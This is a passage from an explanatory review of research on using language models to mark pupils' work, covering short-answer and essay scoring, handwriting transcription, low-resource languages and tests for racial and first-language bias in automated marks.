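| GPT-4 with instructions only | 94% | 0.86 | 15% |
| GPT-4 with three examples added | 93% | 0.83 | 19% |
| GPT-4 told to reason step by step | 97% | 0.93 | 6% |
| Tidying rules, then GPT-4 with instructions only | 96% | 0.92 | 5% |

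A carefully written set of rules marked answers more accurately than GPT-4 unless GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning first, which put it ahead by about one answer in a hundred. Adding examples made GPT-4 slightly less accurate, although it had helped in the reading study. Reasoning also introduced some mistakes. One question asked for the value of the 7 in 4,170,348, and the pupil correctly chose 70,000. GPT-4 reasoned that the value was 700,000 and marked the pupil wrong, despite having the answer key. For a school with a fixed bank of mathematics questions, using rules first and then an LLM seems sensible.

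### How a wrong mark affects estimates of mastery

A tutoring program uses marks to choose what a pupil does next, so small marking errors can add up. In a second experiment, Henkel and colleagues fed the marks into Bayesian knowledge tracing, a standard method of estimating the probability that a pupil has mastered a skill. The estimate starts at 40%, rises with each right answer and falls with each wrong one. The method assumes about a 30% chance each of a lucky guess and a careless slip, and a 5% chance of learning the skill at each attempt. The researchers counted a lesson as mastered when the final estimate reached 90%.

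With these settings, three right answers in a row raise the estimate from 0.40 to 0.63, 0.81 and then 0.91, and the pupil counts as having mastered the lesson. If the software wrongly rejects the third answer, the estimate drops to 0.66, and the pupil needs two more right answers to get past 0.90. In a lesson on turning decimals into fractions, where several answers can be correct, one pupil's estimate was 0.91 using human marks and 0.13 using exact matching, the same figures the method gives for three right answers in a row and three wrong ones.

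Overall, the baseline grader led to a wrong estimate for 6.9% of 2,388 pupils, compared with 2.6% for step-by-step GPT-4. It is hard to know how much of that improvement a real product would get, because the paper describes the baseline as exact matching in one place and as text processing in another. If it was exact matching, the tidying rules alone might account for much of the gain.

The more useful finding is probably that the errors clustered. A grader that is right 96% of the time can therefore still be wrong about nearly everything a particular pupil writes. Exact matching would have credited one pupil with no mastered lessons, although human marks put every lesson that pupil completed above 0.90. Another pupil kept giving correct answers in an unexpected format, had them rejected, and abandoned one lesson after another until reaching one where the format was clear.

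### Newer models on short answers

The GPT-4 results are now out of date. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* reports that GPT-5 gave exactly the human mark on 83.9% of answers to American mathematics questions marked from 0 to 4, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.951. This is roughly human performance, since marks from different human markers of the Massachusetts state tests correlate at 0.95 to 0.97, but about one answer in six still got a different mark from GPT-5.

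Newer models can also reason before answering without special instructions, and users can choose how much. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) measured the effect using plain kappa, which gives no credit for near misses. GPT-5.4's kappa rose from 0.70 with no reasoning to 0.76 with a little, but more reasoning did not raise it further. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 0.79 at every setting. Some reasoning helps, which fits the AMMORE result, but paying for a lot of it seems to add very little.

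Machines still have trouble marking half-right answers. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with an older model and a second human expert. The mark scheme split each answer into ten yes-or-no decisions, and each LLM made every decision three times, with the majority result used. Even so, agreement was weaker on middling answers than on very good or very bad ones. Middling answers also take teachers the most thought to mark, whereas they can spot a blank or perfect answer at a glance.

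These studies used different questions from the Ghana study, so the rise from 0.92 to 0.95 doesn't measure progress. But current models are unlikely to do worse than GPT-4 on simple reading questions, and accuracy no longer looks like the main obstacle to using them for everyday classroom marking of typed factual answers.

### Questions that need interpretation

Studies that use different questions are hard to compare. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) avoided this problem by pooling 890 results from eight studies that all used the same ten questions for American pupils, five about science and five about reading passages. Machine and human marks agreed less on the reading questions, and GPT-style models did worse on average than older kinds of language model.

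The question with the widest gap asked pupils to name one trait of Rose, a character in a story, and support it with a detail. Human markers agreed almost perfectly, with a QWK of 0.968. The best specialised model reached 0.734 and GPT-4 reached 0.495. When Hardy tried to reproduce the problem, models often wrongly accepted "frustrated" or "helping" as traits, when these describe a passing feeling or an action. Giving the models more detailed instructions and the full story made little difference.

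Human markers found that question the easiest of the ten to mark consistently. Across all ten, how closely human markers agreed with each other did not predict how closely the machine agreed with them. On this evidence, an exam board would have to test the software on each question separately, rather than assume it can automate the ones on which examiners rarely disagree.

The poor results of GPT-style models need careful interpretation, because most of the older models had trained on more than a thousand marked answers to the same question, while many of the GPT-style models had only instructions. Hardy tries to adjust for this statistically, but advises readers to trust the direction of the effects and not their size. An exam board could collect that many marked answers, but a class teacher can't, and a model trained on one question may be useless on another. Henkel, Roberts and colleagues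 cite a winning entry in an American scoring competition, whose QWK fell from 0.84 to below 0.50 on a separate set of answers designed to test whether it would generalise.

The meta-analysis is also a poor guide to what the best models can do today. Its newest model was GPT-4.1 mini, and 360 of the 890 results came from a single study of older models given only instructions, with a median QWK of 0.45. It is better evidence about which questions are hard to mark by machine. It also gives a reason to distrust studies with more favourable results. Hardy found 75 studies that had tested modern language models on these questions, and 65 of them either did not report QWK or left out some of the ten questions. Hardy concludes that researchers are hiding bad results. That may be too harsh, but selective reporting would make published agreement look better than it is.

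### Essays

Essays give a machine much more to judge. Brazil's national school-leaving exam, ENEM, has an essay that human graders score on five traits, including grammar, argument and cohesion. Each trait gets 0 to 200 points in steps of 40. Developers have mostly trained scoring software on practice essays from websites, because the government releases very few real exam essays.

Rossman, Silveira and Mauá (2026), in *Evaluating Automated Scoring Models on Official ENEM Essays*, asked people to donate their own exam essays and official marks. They collected 157 essays and kept 43 for testing, leaving 114 for training. Three models trained on practice essays reached an average QWK of 0.34 to 0.39 on the official ones. Further training on official essays raised this to between 0.43 and 0.48. GPT-4o, given only instructions, scored 0.33. Models trained only on the 114 official essays scored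 lowest, at 0.16 to 0.20.

None of these results would justify letting software decide who goes to university. But they are a weak test of what the exam authority could build, because it holds millions of marked essays and the researchers had only 114. Most of the people who donated essays were already at university, so few of the essays were weak. Candidates see only the average of their graders' marks, so the study could not measure how closely human graders agree with each other.

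A second Brazilian study, *Automated Essay Scoring for Brazilian Portuguese* (Barbosa and Mauá, 2026), tested 15 models on 385 practice essays covering 38 topics, always on topics the models had not seen in training. The best QWK for each trait ranged from 0.60 to 0.73, and no model was best on all five traits. Two expert graders agreed with each other at only 0.45 to 0.64 on the separate traits, and their agreement with the marks the practice website had given was mostly below 0.50.

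*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Cardiff University, used 50 bioscience essays by first-year British undergraduates. The researchers chose essays of about 1,500 words that covered a wide range of marks. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria. The researchers then had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark the same essays under four conditions, ranging from the mark scheme alone to the mark scheme plus examples of human marks and feedback.

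The models' mean marks were fairly close to the human mean of 66.1, ranging from 3.6 marks lower to 7.3 higher. On individual essays, though, the differences ranged from 24 marks below the human mark to 21 above. The models tended to mark weaker essays too high and stronger ones too low. According to the researchers' statistical analysis, an essay that a human had marked at 50 would get about 16 marks more from the models, and one marked at 80 would get about 13 fewer. The two essays would then score about 66 and 67, almost eliminating the 30-mark gap between them.

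The design explains some of this. Each essay had only one human marker, so an essay that got 80 had probably been a little lucky, and a second human would have tended to mark it lower too. But luck can't account for most of the effect. If two human markers correlated at 0.7 and used the same range of marks, the 30-mark gap between those essays would shrink on average to about 21 with the second marker, whereas with the models it shrank to about one. Corsi and colleagues found the same pull towards the middle, though weaker, in their 761 psychology assignments.

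Both models gave their most generous and most closely bunched marks when they marked all the essays one after another in the same chat, which is how a busy teacher would use a chatbot. Kay and colleagues could not explain why. Showing the models human marks and feedback helped only a little, and not consistently.

### Why the results differ

Most of the gap between a QWK of 0.95 in one study and 0.33 in another probably has more ordinary causes than a mistake by one group of researchers.

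In Ghana, marking essentially meant checking whether the pupil had found the right fact, whereas the Cardiff markers had to place a long essay on a scale from 0 to 100, using descriptions such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding". Experienced academics learn from colleagues what those words mean in practice. Kay and colleagues suspect that a model given only the words tends towards the middle of the scale, and they suggest mark schemes with more concrete differences between levels. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

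Length matters mainly because longer work involves more of these judgements, but it is not an absolute barrier. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) used GPT-5 family models to summarise essays and a separately trained program to score the summaries. Agreement with human marks (QWK) was 0.83 to 0.84, and the full-size GPT-5 did no better than its cheaper versions. A program trained on plenty of marked essays can evidently do well without reading the whole text, at least at reproducing human marks.

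Some of the variation comes from how QWK is calculated. QWK falls when nearly all the work is of similar quality, as it did with the ten puddle answers. In the official ENEM study, one model gave almost every essay the top score for development of the topic. That score was correct for 27 of the 43 essays, yet the model's QWK was slightly below zero. Rounding can affect QWK nearly as much. The official marks are averages that can fall between the 40-point steps, but the models could only give whole steps. Rounding the official scores differently moved QWK for one model's grammar marks from 0.31 to 0.50. To interpret a single QWK figure in a sales brochure, a buyer needs to know the spread of the marks and how they were rounded.

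A model that avoids extreme marks can score well against graders who often disagree, because a mark halfway between two graders' marks is closer to each than they are to each other. On argument, the best model for Brazilian practice essays had a QWK of 0.73 with the expert graders, who agreed with each other at only 0.59. This doesn't make the model a better judge of argument than the experts. Barbosa and Mauá calculated that averaging the two experts' marks would score 0.88 on the same measure.

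Newer models do not always match human marks more closely. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 on the Ghanaian answers, with a QWK of 0.92 against 0.78, but GPT-5.1 Instant bunched its essay marks about as badly as GPT-4o. Stronger models have come out since and may do better on essays, but an exam board would need evidence of that from its own scripts.

### What agreement cannot show

Agreement scores are calculated as if the human mark is correct. One Rori question asked for 3² + 3¹, and a pupil replied "=6+6 =12". The educators marked this as correct because 12 is the right answer. GPT-4 marked it wrong because the pupil's working does not follow from the question, which works out as 9 + 3. The study counts this as a machine error. A teacher would probably want to know about the faulty working, since the pupil may well think 3² means 3 × 2.

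Machine and human totals can also match even when their marks on individual criteria differ widely. In the Cardiff study, one model's average for content was 16 marks above the human average, while its overall average was only 7 above. A student who used the breakdown to decide what to work on would get poor advice even if the total was right.

Repeating the test doesn't reveal such problems, because the models usually give similar marks each time, even when those marks are wrong. When the Cardiff team had each model mark 15 of the essays five times, the overall mark for an essay typically varied by only about two marks. GPT-4 changed its verdict on seven of the 1,068 Ghanaian answers when it marked them again.

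The pupils in Ghana and the ENEM candidates wrote by hand, but the grading software was tested on transcripts. People transcribed the answers in Ghana. In Brazil, language models produced a first transcript, people corrected it against the original, and the team discarded illegible essays. A school that photographs exercise books has nobody to do this work, so its grading errors will include those caused by misread handwriting.

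## Handwritten work and low-resource languages

Software can't mark an exercise book until someone has photographed it and a model has read the handwriting, and errors accumulate across these stages. If 98% of photographs are clear enough to use, the software correctly reads 95% of the answers in them, and it gives the right mark to 95% of the answers it has read correctly, then only about 88% of answers (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95) get through all three stages without a mistake.

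When only the final answer counts, software that misreads handwriting mostly hurts pupils who were right. *Seeing the Big Picture* (Henkel, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a worksheet question from Ghana that asks how many of a library's 858 books have been borrowed if 650 remain on the shelves. The answer is 208. If a girl writes 208 with a zero that looks like a 6, and the software reads it as 268, she loses the mark. Any written comment will probably tell her to practise subtraction, which she can already do. If a boy wrongly answers 268 and the software reads it as 288, he still gets no mark, as he should. A misreading would help him only if it happened to produce 208.

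### Reading errors and marking errors

Henkel and colleagues tested four models on 288 handwritten answers from middle school pupils at Rising Academies, the school network behind the WhatsApp mathematics tutor Rori. The models saw scanned worksheets, about five questions at a time. For each question, they had to report the pupil's final answer and say whether it was correct. Human graders rarely disagreed about these answers, so when a model differed from them, it was nearly always wrong.

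| Model | Final answers read correctly | Marks that would be right if misreading were the only problem | Marks actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 90% | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 | 76% | 88% | 84% |

The third column is an estimate based on the library example. About half of the pupils' answers were wrong, and a misread wrong answer usually still looks wrong. If misreadings were equally common in right and wrong answers, and never produced the right answer by luck, an 11% misreading rate would make only about 5% of the marks wrong. The researchers suggest that Gemini and Claude 3.7 marked better than they read because they used the mathematical context to make up for unclear writing. That may be true, but the estimate can account for Gemini's result without it.

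GPT-4.1 read the answers nearly as well as Gemini but marked them far less accurately, so most of its wrong marks probably came from the marking stage. In one question, pupils had to find the length of a pipe when a fifth of it was 3 metres. One pupil's working was muddled but the answer, 15, was right. GPT-4.1 read the 15 correctly but marked it wrong. The instructions contained no answer key, so the models also had to solve each problem. A school with an answer key could use a model only to read the answer and a simple rule to compare it with the key. This would probably have closed much of the gap between GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

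These were favourable conditions, with clear scans and a printed space for each final answer. Children's ordinary exam papers seem harder to grade. Researchers in Indonesia tried transcription followed by automated grading on 646 handwritten exam papers from fourth-graders at six schools, containing more than 14,000 answers in mathematics and English. The vision-language model often misread the children's handwriting, and its errors carried over into the marks.

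Drawings are harder for the models to mark than numbers. Henkel and colleagues also gave the four models 150 drawings by American primary pupils, including number lines and shapes. From the images alone, the models gave the same mark as the settled human mark on 61% to 64% of the drawings. When a person added a written description of each drawing, this rose to 72% to 75%. Two mathematics teachers marking the drawings independently had agreed on about 76%, so with descriptions the models matched the settled marks nearly as often as the teachers matched each other.

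### Transcribing first or marking the image

If a system transcribes handwriting before grading it, researchers can substitute an error-free transcript and measure how much misreadings affect the marks. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* with 513 handwritten solutions from a circuit analysis course at an American university. GPT-5.1 graded each solution from a transcript corrected by experts and from transcripts by six AI models. The researchers compared its marks with an expert's.

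Gemini 3 Pro read the solutions most accurately, but still made at least one mistake in 38% of them. The least accurate model, the small Qwen3-VL-8B, made at least one in 85%. About 20% of the small model's mistakes changed the marking, compared with 8% of Gemini's. Given the number of mistakes per solution, this works out to roughly one mistake that changed the marking in every 22 solutions for Gemini and one in every two for the small model.

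GPT-5.1 deducted exactly the right marks on 74% of solutions when it graded from the experts' transcripts, and it did just as well with Gemini's. Almost all of the remaining error with Gemini's transcripts therefore came from the marking. When GPT-5.1 graded from its own transcripts, it was right on 62% of solutions. A graduate teaching assistant was right on 81%. Gemini may have had a slight advantage, because the experts had started from an earlier Gemini model's transcripts and that model also searched for the misreadings.

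Misread characters, such as 20000 transcribed as 2a000 or a lost minus sign, changed marks more often than misread diagrams did. Most of the harmful misreadings cost students marks, as in the library example. Sun and colleagues therefore tested a second check on other students' work, covering only solutions that had lost marks. GPT-5.1 looked for signs of misreading, regraded most of these solutions and sent the doubtful ones, 3% to 4% of the total, to a teaching assistant. Exact agreement with the expert rose from 70% to 74% with one reader and from 67% to 76% with another. The check adds little manual marking, but it can't catch a student who gained marks through a misreading.

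A model that marks the image directly can use arrows, sketches and crossings-out that a transcript might lose. It can also compare an unclear handwritten zero with the pupil's other zeros. But it has the question as well as the answer, and may fill in the expected answer instead of reading what the pupil wrote. *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Perš, Muhovič and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built for university quizzes in Slovenian. In rare cases a model invented an answer for a question the student had left blank, so the team added a separate step that checks whether there is any answer to grade. On one quiz from a class of about 15, the system's marks differed from the lecturer's by about 8 points out of 100 on average.

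Neither team ran both designs on the same scripts, so their results don't show which is more accurate. Transcribing first looks better for classroom arithmetic, because a teacher can check the transcript and a rule can do the marking. For geometry or long working, marking the image avoids the need to describe a diagram in words.

Reading short handwritten answers is now a much smaller problem. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) reports about 98% accuracy on handwritten exam answers, including ones that students had crossed out or written outside the answer cell. At that rate, about a third of scripts in a 20-answer exam would still contain at least one misreading (1 − 0.98²⁰), if the errors were independent. In the paper's test, three of 61 exams would have received a worse grade, and the students caught all three when they reviewed their own work.

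### Additive criteria in a Belgian entrance exam

In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) marked images directly on a much larger scale. They used 1,752 handwritten scripts from the June 2026 mathematics entrance exam for civil engineering in French-speaking Belgium. The exam had four papers, with about 440 scripts for each.

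Their software cuts out the part of the page that holds one question and the candidate's answer. It sends the image to a model with a list of criteria, each worth a fixed number of marks. The model decides whether the answer meets each criterion and writes a justification for the examiner and a comment for the candidate. It never proposes a total. An ordinary program works that out:

total = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

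Here w is the number of marks for a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. One question, worth 8 marks, asked for every solution of sin²(4x) + cos⁴(2x) = 1. Schaus and Ronval illustrate the method with an invented answer to it:

| Criterion | Marks available | Marks given |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the double-angle formula | 2 | 2 |
| Factorises the equation | 2 | 2 |
| Solves the first case, sin(2x) = 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
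| Solves the second case, cos²(2x) = 1/3 | 2 | 0 |
| States the full set of solutions clearly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 8 | 6 |

The answer loses 2 marks because it takes only the positive square root of 1/3 and so misses some solutions.

The criteria can only add marks. Schaus and Ronval rewrote the examiners' mark schemes that mixed credit with penalties, so that an answer meeting every criterion gets exactly full marks. They use a program to add up the marks because a model asked for an overall mark may add wrongly or vary in harshness from script to script, and nobody can see how it reached the number. Each criterion gets a separate decision, which an examiner can change while leaving the others alone. The method does not make those decisions correct, so if the model misreads a minus sign, the program will add up the wrong marks.

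Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, gave marks close to those of the human examiners. Its totals differed from theirs by 5% to 7% of the available marks on average, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. With the pass mark set at half the available marks, Gemini and the examiners agreed on whether the candidate passed for 92% of geometry scripts and 85% of trigonometry scripts. About 65 of the 442 trigonometry candidates would have had a different result, most of them close to the pass mark. The study has only the official human marks, so it can't show how many results a second human examiner would have changed.

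Some of the disagreements were the examiners' mistakes. On a few blank answers, for example, an examiner had clicked the option for a fully correct answer, which was next to the option for no answer. Candidates who reviewed their scripts had generally reported mistakes that lowered their marks, but nobody had reported mistakes in their favour. Student review therefore cannot be relied on to catch marks given in error, and it offers no protection where candidates never see their marked scripts.

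Gemini was also fairly consistent. When it marked the geometry paper four times, two runs differed by an average of about 0.6 marks out of 40. But 23 of the 435 candidates passed on some runs and failed on others. A board could send scripts like these to an examiner.

An exam board that can't send scripts to a foreign company might prefer an open model, which it can run on its own computers. The compact open model in the Belgian study, GLM 5.3 Flash, did nearly as well as Gemini on geometry. On calculus it gave almost 5 marks too many out of 50, and its pass/fail decisions matched the examiners' on only 77% of scripts. It tended to accept steps that resembled the right formula. Giving an open model sample answers may not help. Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, tested several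 open models on 485 undergraduate exam answers, and sample answers lowered agreement with human marks in every usable comparison.

### From university scripts to children's exercise books

The Belgian candidates hoped to study engineering and wrote on printed templates that the university then scanned. Ten-year-olds form letters less regularly, and a teacher may have to photograph their work with a cheap phone in poor light. Their sums are easier to mark, but Gemini's success with calculus is weak evidence that it can read their writing. Mathematics also provides more clues than prose, because each line of working should follow from the one before, which helps a model identify an unclear digit. Context is less help with a child's sentence, which may contain spelling mistakes that the software has to preserve.

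Layout matters nearly as much as handwriting. The Belgian software would miss work continued outside the answer box, and a pupil copying questions from a blackboard into an exercise book has no boxes. An exam board can easily print templates and may already scan its scripts. It would also need few examples, because Schaus and Ronval refined their criteria on no more than five scripts per question, whereas older scoring programs often trained on more than a thousand marked answers. So the method is much easier to set up for a national exam than for everyday classwork.

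The Belgian study's first author also developed the software it tested, so a trial by an independent group would be useful. The Ghanaian worksheets are better evidence about schoolchildren, but there were only 288 answers, all in arithmetic and basic algebra. Newer models would probably read them better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but a school system would need to test those models on photographs from its own classrooms, including blurred ones, before relying on that improvement.

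### Marking in languages with little digital text

Unclear handwriting probably causes more reading errors in languages that a model has had little training in. When a letter is hard to make out, the model relies on the words most common in its training data, which contains far more English than Hausa. It may replace a word from the pupil's home language with a similar English one.

Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Ended High-Stakes Examinations with LLMs*, tested the effect of language on its own by giving GPT-4o text instead of page images. They used 1,016 answers in Finnish to a 15-mark question from Finland's school-leaving exam in geography. The question asked students to describe three types of rainfall. The researchers gave GPT-4o the relevant textbook material and the official marking guidelines, had it mark each answer five times, and used the most frequent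 mark.

In Finnish, 75% of GPT-4o's marks were within two marks of the official one, and 3% were at least five marks away. It usually marked weak answers too generously and the best ones too harshly, much as other models did with British students' essays. The researchers then translated into English the 254 answers where GPT-4o had been off by at least three marks, and had it mark them again. The share of all answers marked within two marks of the official one rose to 85%.

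That comparison favours translation because the researchers re-marked only the 254 answers with the worst matches. A second marking in any language might have improved some of those. The other 762 already matched well, and re-marking them in translation could have made some matches worse. If it had pushed about 13% of them more than two marks away, the entire gain would have disappeared. A fairer test would translate all 1,016 answers.

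Translation might still help. Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra point out that Finnish word endings and compound words can hide the key terms a marker looks for. Swahili and isiZulu also build long words from many parts, so the same could happen in those languages. But in the Finnish study, one of the researchers, who was fluent in both languages and had written the textbook chapter, checked every translation. A school using machine translation wouldn't have that check, so students could lose marks because of translation errors. Translation also doesn't help when the subject being graded is the language itself.

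Finnish is low-resource mainly by comparison with English. It has much more digital text than most African languages, so GPT-4o would probably mark worse in Hausa or Amharic than it did in Finnish. Newer models may do better in all of these languages.

Very few studies seem to have tested grading in African languages. Arabic is the main exception, with work including *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) and several earlier scoring systems. Published studies of grading in Swahili, Hausa, Amharic or isiZulu are hard to find. *Investigating the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Reflective Assessment Methods* (2023) tested four models on reflective essays and warned that they supported indigenous languages poorly. The models also wrote their feedback in English, so users couldn't judge it in their own languages. Models have improved a lot since 2023, but without tests on marked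 answers in these languages, a ministry has no good way to know how well they grade.

Speech has received more attention, because an early reading test usually requires an adult to listen to one child at a time. *How artificial intelligence is shaping foundational learning assessments in Africa*, an article from the Association for the Development of Education in Africa (ADEA), describes early work on automated reading tests in South Africa, Morocco and Tanzania. It also mentions a collection of more than 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages. Most of the large collections contain adults' speech, and recordings do little to help software mark written answers.

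### African trials and weak connections

ADEA reports that developers are testing software to mark handwritten work, including mathematics. The only project it names in this context is in Rwanda, where Rising Academies is testing tools that help teachers analyse pupils' problem-solving and adapt lessons. The article gives no accuracy figures. It is based on a 2025 workshop in Nairobi, where participants wanted AI to check assessments for mistakes before anyone used it to score them.

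Other accounts of Rising's work in Rwanda describe a WhatsApp chatbot called Tari, but it isn't clear whether this is the project ADEA means. In *Teachers-in-the-Lead*, Burgess (2026) lists Tari as a tool to help teachers prepare and deliver lessons, in Kinyarwanda and English. Tari's trial involved 13 teachers and four school leaders at two government primary schools. EdTech Hub (2026), the research partnership that supported the trial, includes help with pupil assessment among Tari's uses. Neither description is evidence that software can mark Rwandan pupils' handwriting.

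Rising has also tested handwriting recognition, according to an undated article by the consultancy Dalberg that doesn't name the country. The first tool was 62% accurate, and a later one from Amazon reached 86%, though staff would still have to correct some of its output. The article doesn't explain what the percentages measure. If 86% refers to single characters, the Amazon tool would read a four-digit answer correctly about 55% of the time (0.86⁴). If it refers to whole answers, the tool was nearly as accurate as Gemini, which reached 89% on the Ghanaian worksheets.

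Even an accurate grading system needs infrastructure that many schools lack. Burgess cites a survey of more than 800 teachers in 29 low- and middle-income countries, of whom only 45% had reliable electricity, internet and devices at school. *Escreva mais* (Lobo, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) describes a Brazilian app of the same name ("Write More") that is meant to work around this. A teacher chooses the essay topic and the pupil, then photographs the handwritten essay with an ordinary phone. The app stores the photographs until the phone has a connection, then uploads them, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash transcribes and marks each essay. The teacher can see the results in the app and get a detailed report by email.

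The developers describe the app as working offline, but the marking needs a connection. A teacher could photograph essays at a school with no signal and get the marks after travelling to a town. This would be fine for an essay due back next week, but much less useful for a quiz meant to guide tomorrow's lesson. The teacher may also find out that the software can't read a photograph only after the pupils have taken their essays home, so an app like this should ideally check for blur on the phone.

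Escreva Mais was still in user testing in 2025, and Lobo and colleagues report no accuracy results for it. Its criteria follow those of Brazil's national exam and lower secondary schools, and teachers can't adapt them to other kinds of writing. It also counts regional varieties of Portuguese as departures from the formal standard, as the national exam does.

The developers plan to study open models that could run on the phone, which would remove the wait for a connection. But the small open models in the American and Belgian tests made more mistakes than the best commercial ones, and most phones would need even smaller models. Schools with the worst connections could end up with the least accurate marks.

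## Tests for bias, shortcuts and gaming

Software can agree well with human markers on average and still mark some pupils unfairly. If it undermarks a way of writing that only one pupil in 20 uses, the overall agreement figure will barely change.

In a group comparison, software marks real answers that people have already marked, and researchers check whether the difference between machine and human marks is the same for every group of pupils. In 2024 the testing organisation ETS did this with more than 13,000 American school essays. *Study finds anti-Asian racial bias in AI grading* (General, 2024) reports that GPT-4o gave an average of 2.8 and human graders 3.7. For Asian American pupils the averages were 3.2 and 4.3. GPT-4o's marks were therefore 0.9 points lower than human marks overall and 1.1 points lower for Asian Americans.

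That extra 0.2 points could be due to racial bias, or to how rarely GPT-4o gives top marks. According to The Hechinger Report, human graders gave 732 essays the top score of 6, while GPT-4o gave it to three. Asian American pupils had the highest marks from both, so a grader that almost never awards a 6 would lower their marks the most even if it had no racial bias. A group comparison alone can't separate these explanations. It also treats the human marks as correct, so it misses any bias that people and software share.

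In a changed-feature test, researchers take one answer, change one feature, such as the pupil's stated race or the spelling, and have the software mark both versions. If the marks consistently differ, the change must be the cause, but the result applies only to that change and doesn't show how much real pupils lose. The software also has to mark each version several times, because an LLM may give the same text different marks. If the change affects the wording, somebody has to check that the new version still deserves the same mark.

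### First language

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested for bias by comparing groups of writers with different first languages. The 12,100 essays came from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 from each of 11 first languages. Gayed had trained an open model, Google's Gemma 3, on 480 marked essays about other topics. The human marks were available only as three broad bands.

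Within every band, the model gave higher marks to speakers of European languages than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.21 in the low band, 0.33 in the middle and 0.30 at the top. Of the essays that people had put in the low band, the model put 52% of those by speakers of European languages in a higher band, but only 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages. The model also gave Arabic speakers lower marks than the average for their band, and Hindi speakers higher ones.

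The mix of training essays doesn't explain this, because Korean and Spanish speakers had written nearly equal numbers of them, yet the model undermarked one group and overmarked the other. The wide bands could explain part of the gap. About 43% of the European essays were in the top band, against 22% of the East Asian ones, so the European essays in the middle band were probably nearer its upper edge. But if each group's marks were normally distributed, this would create a gap of only about 0.1 in the middle band and almost none in the low band. Errors in the human marks might account for some of the rest, but the model probably has some real bias.

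Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested whether a model marks pupils differently when it correctly identifies them as non-native English speakers. GPT-4o classified the writers of about 5,600 essays by American pupils as native or non-native speakers, and marked the essays in a separate session. About 82% of the classifications were correct, but about 90% of the writers were native speakers, so labelling every writer "native" would have been more accurate.

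When GPT-4o correctly guessed whether a writer was a native English speaker, its marks for non-native writers were further from the human marks than its marks for native writers, by about 0.2 points on a six-point scale. When it guessed wrongly or was unsure, the difference almost disappeared. The model may therefore be recognising non-native writers and marking them differently. But the pupils it recognises are probably those whose English is least standard, and their essays may be harder to mark for other reasons. On some topics the pattern was reversed. Differences between boys and girls were minimal, and Yang and colleagues cite an earlier test of GPT-4 that found no significant difference by first language.

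### Stated race

Hardy's meta-analysis of short-answer scoring also includes a small changed-feature test. On 1 May 2024, Hardy twice gave ChatGPT the same story about an astronaut by an American third-grader and asked for feedback and a mark for writing conventions. The two requests differed by one word, which described the pupil as White or Black. ChatGPT gave the "White" pupil 1 out of 2 and the "Black" pupil 0. It described the spelling and grammar mistakes as "several" in one case and "numerous" in the other.

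This result is striking, but it comes from a single pair. If ChatGPT had been equally likely to give this story 0 or 1 whatever the pupil's race, the "White" pupil would still have scored higher in a quarter of such pairs. Hardy uses it to show how easily biased output can arise, not to estimate how often it does. Hardy also ran a larger experiment on software that drafts support plans for pupils with special needs. Across 69 distinct plans, the software recommended small-group or one-to-one teaching for 81% of pupils described as White and 28% of those described as Black.

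Larger tests of marking give less clear results. Melissa Warr of New Mexico State University and colleagues had ChatGPT score identical writing with different descriptions of the pupil. *BAIS*, a post on Punya Mishra's blog, reports no significant difference in scores between pupils described as "Black" and "White", but substantial gaps by family income and type of school. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of research on LLMs in education, describes an experiment by Warr with ChatGPT 3.5 in which race also affected scores. Both accounts concern models that are now obsolete.

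Written feedback may be more sensitive than marks to how a pupil is described. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders. When the instructions described the writer as Black, Hispanic, an English learner or a pupil with a learning disability, the models often gave more praise and less useful criticism of the same essay. Such feedback may not tell pupils what they need to fix. A name associated with a particular group had a weaker and less consistent effect.

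Results like these depend heavily on the cue used to signal a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical study, cites research in which different cues for the same group changed both the size and the direction of the apparent bias. It also cites a test in hiring, lending and medicine that changed only the applicant's name, and none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Averages can also hide large effects on individual documents. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that changing only a file's name altered the scores of identical documents. One label had no average effect because its effects on individual documents cancelled out, though the experiment used only four documents.

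Schools can avoid much of this problem by giving the software a candidate number and no other information about the pupil. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) found in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts* that LLMs are poor at inferring race from essays, so this may work fairly well for race. It won't work for language background, which shows in the writing.

### Informal and non-standard English

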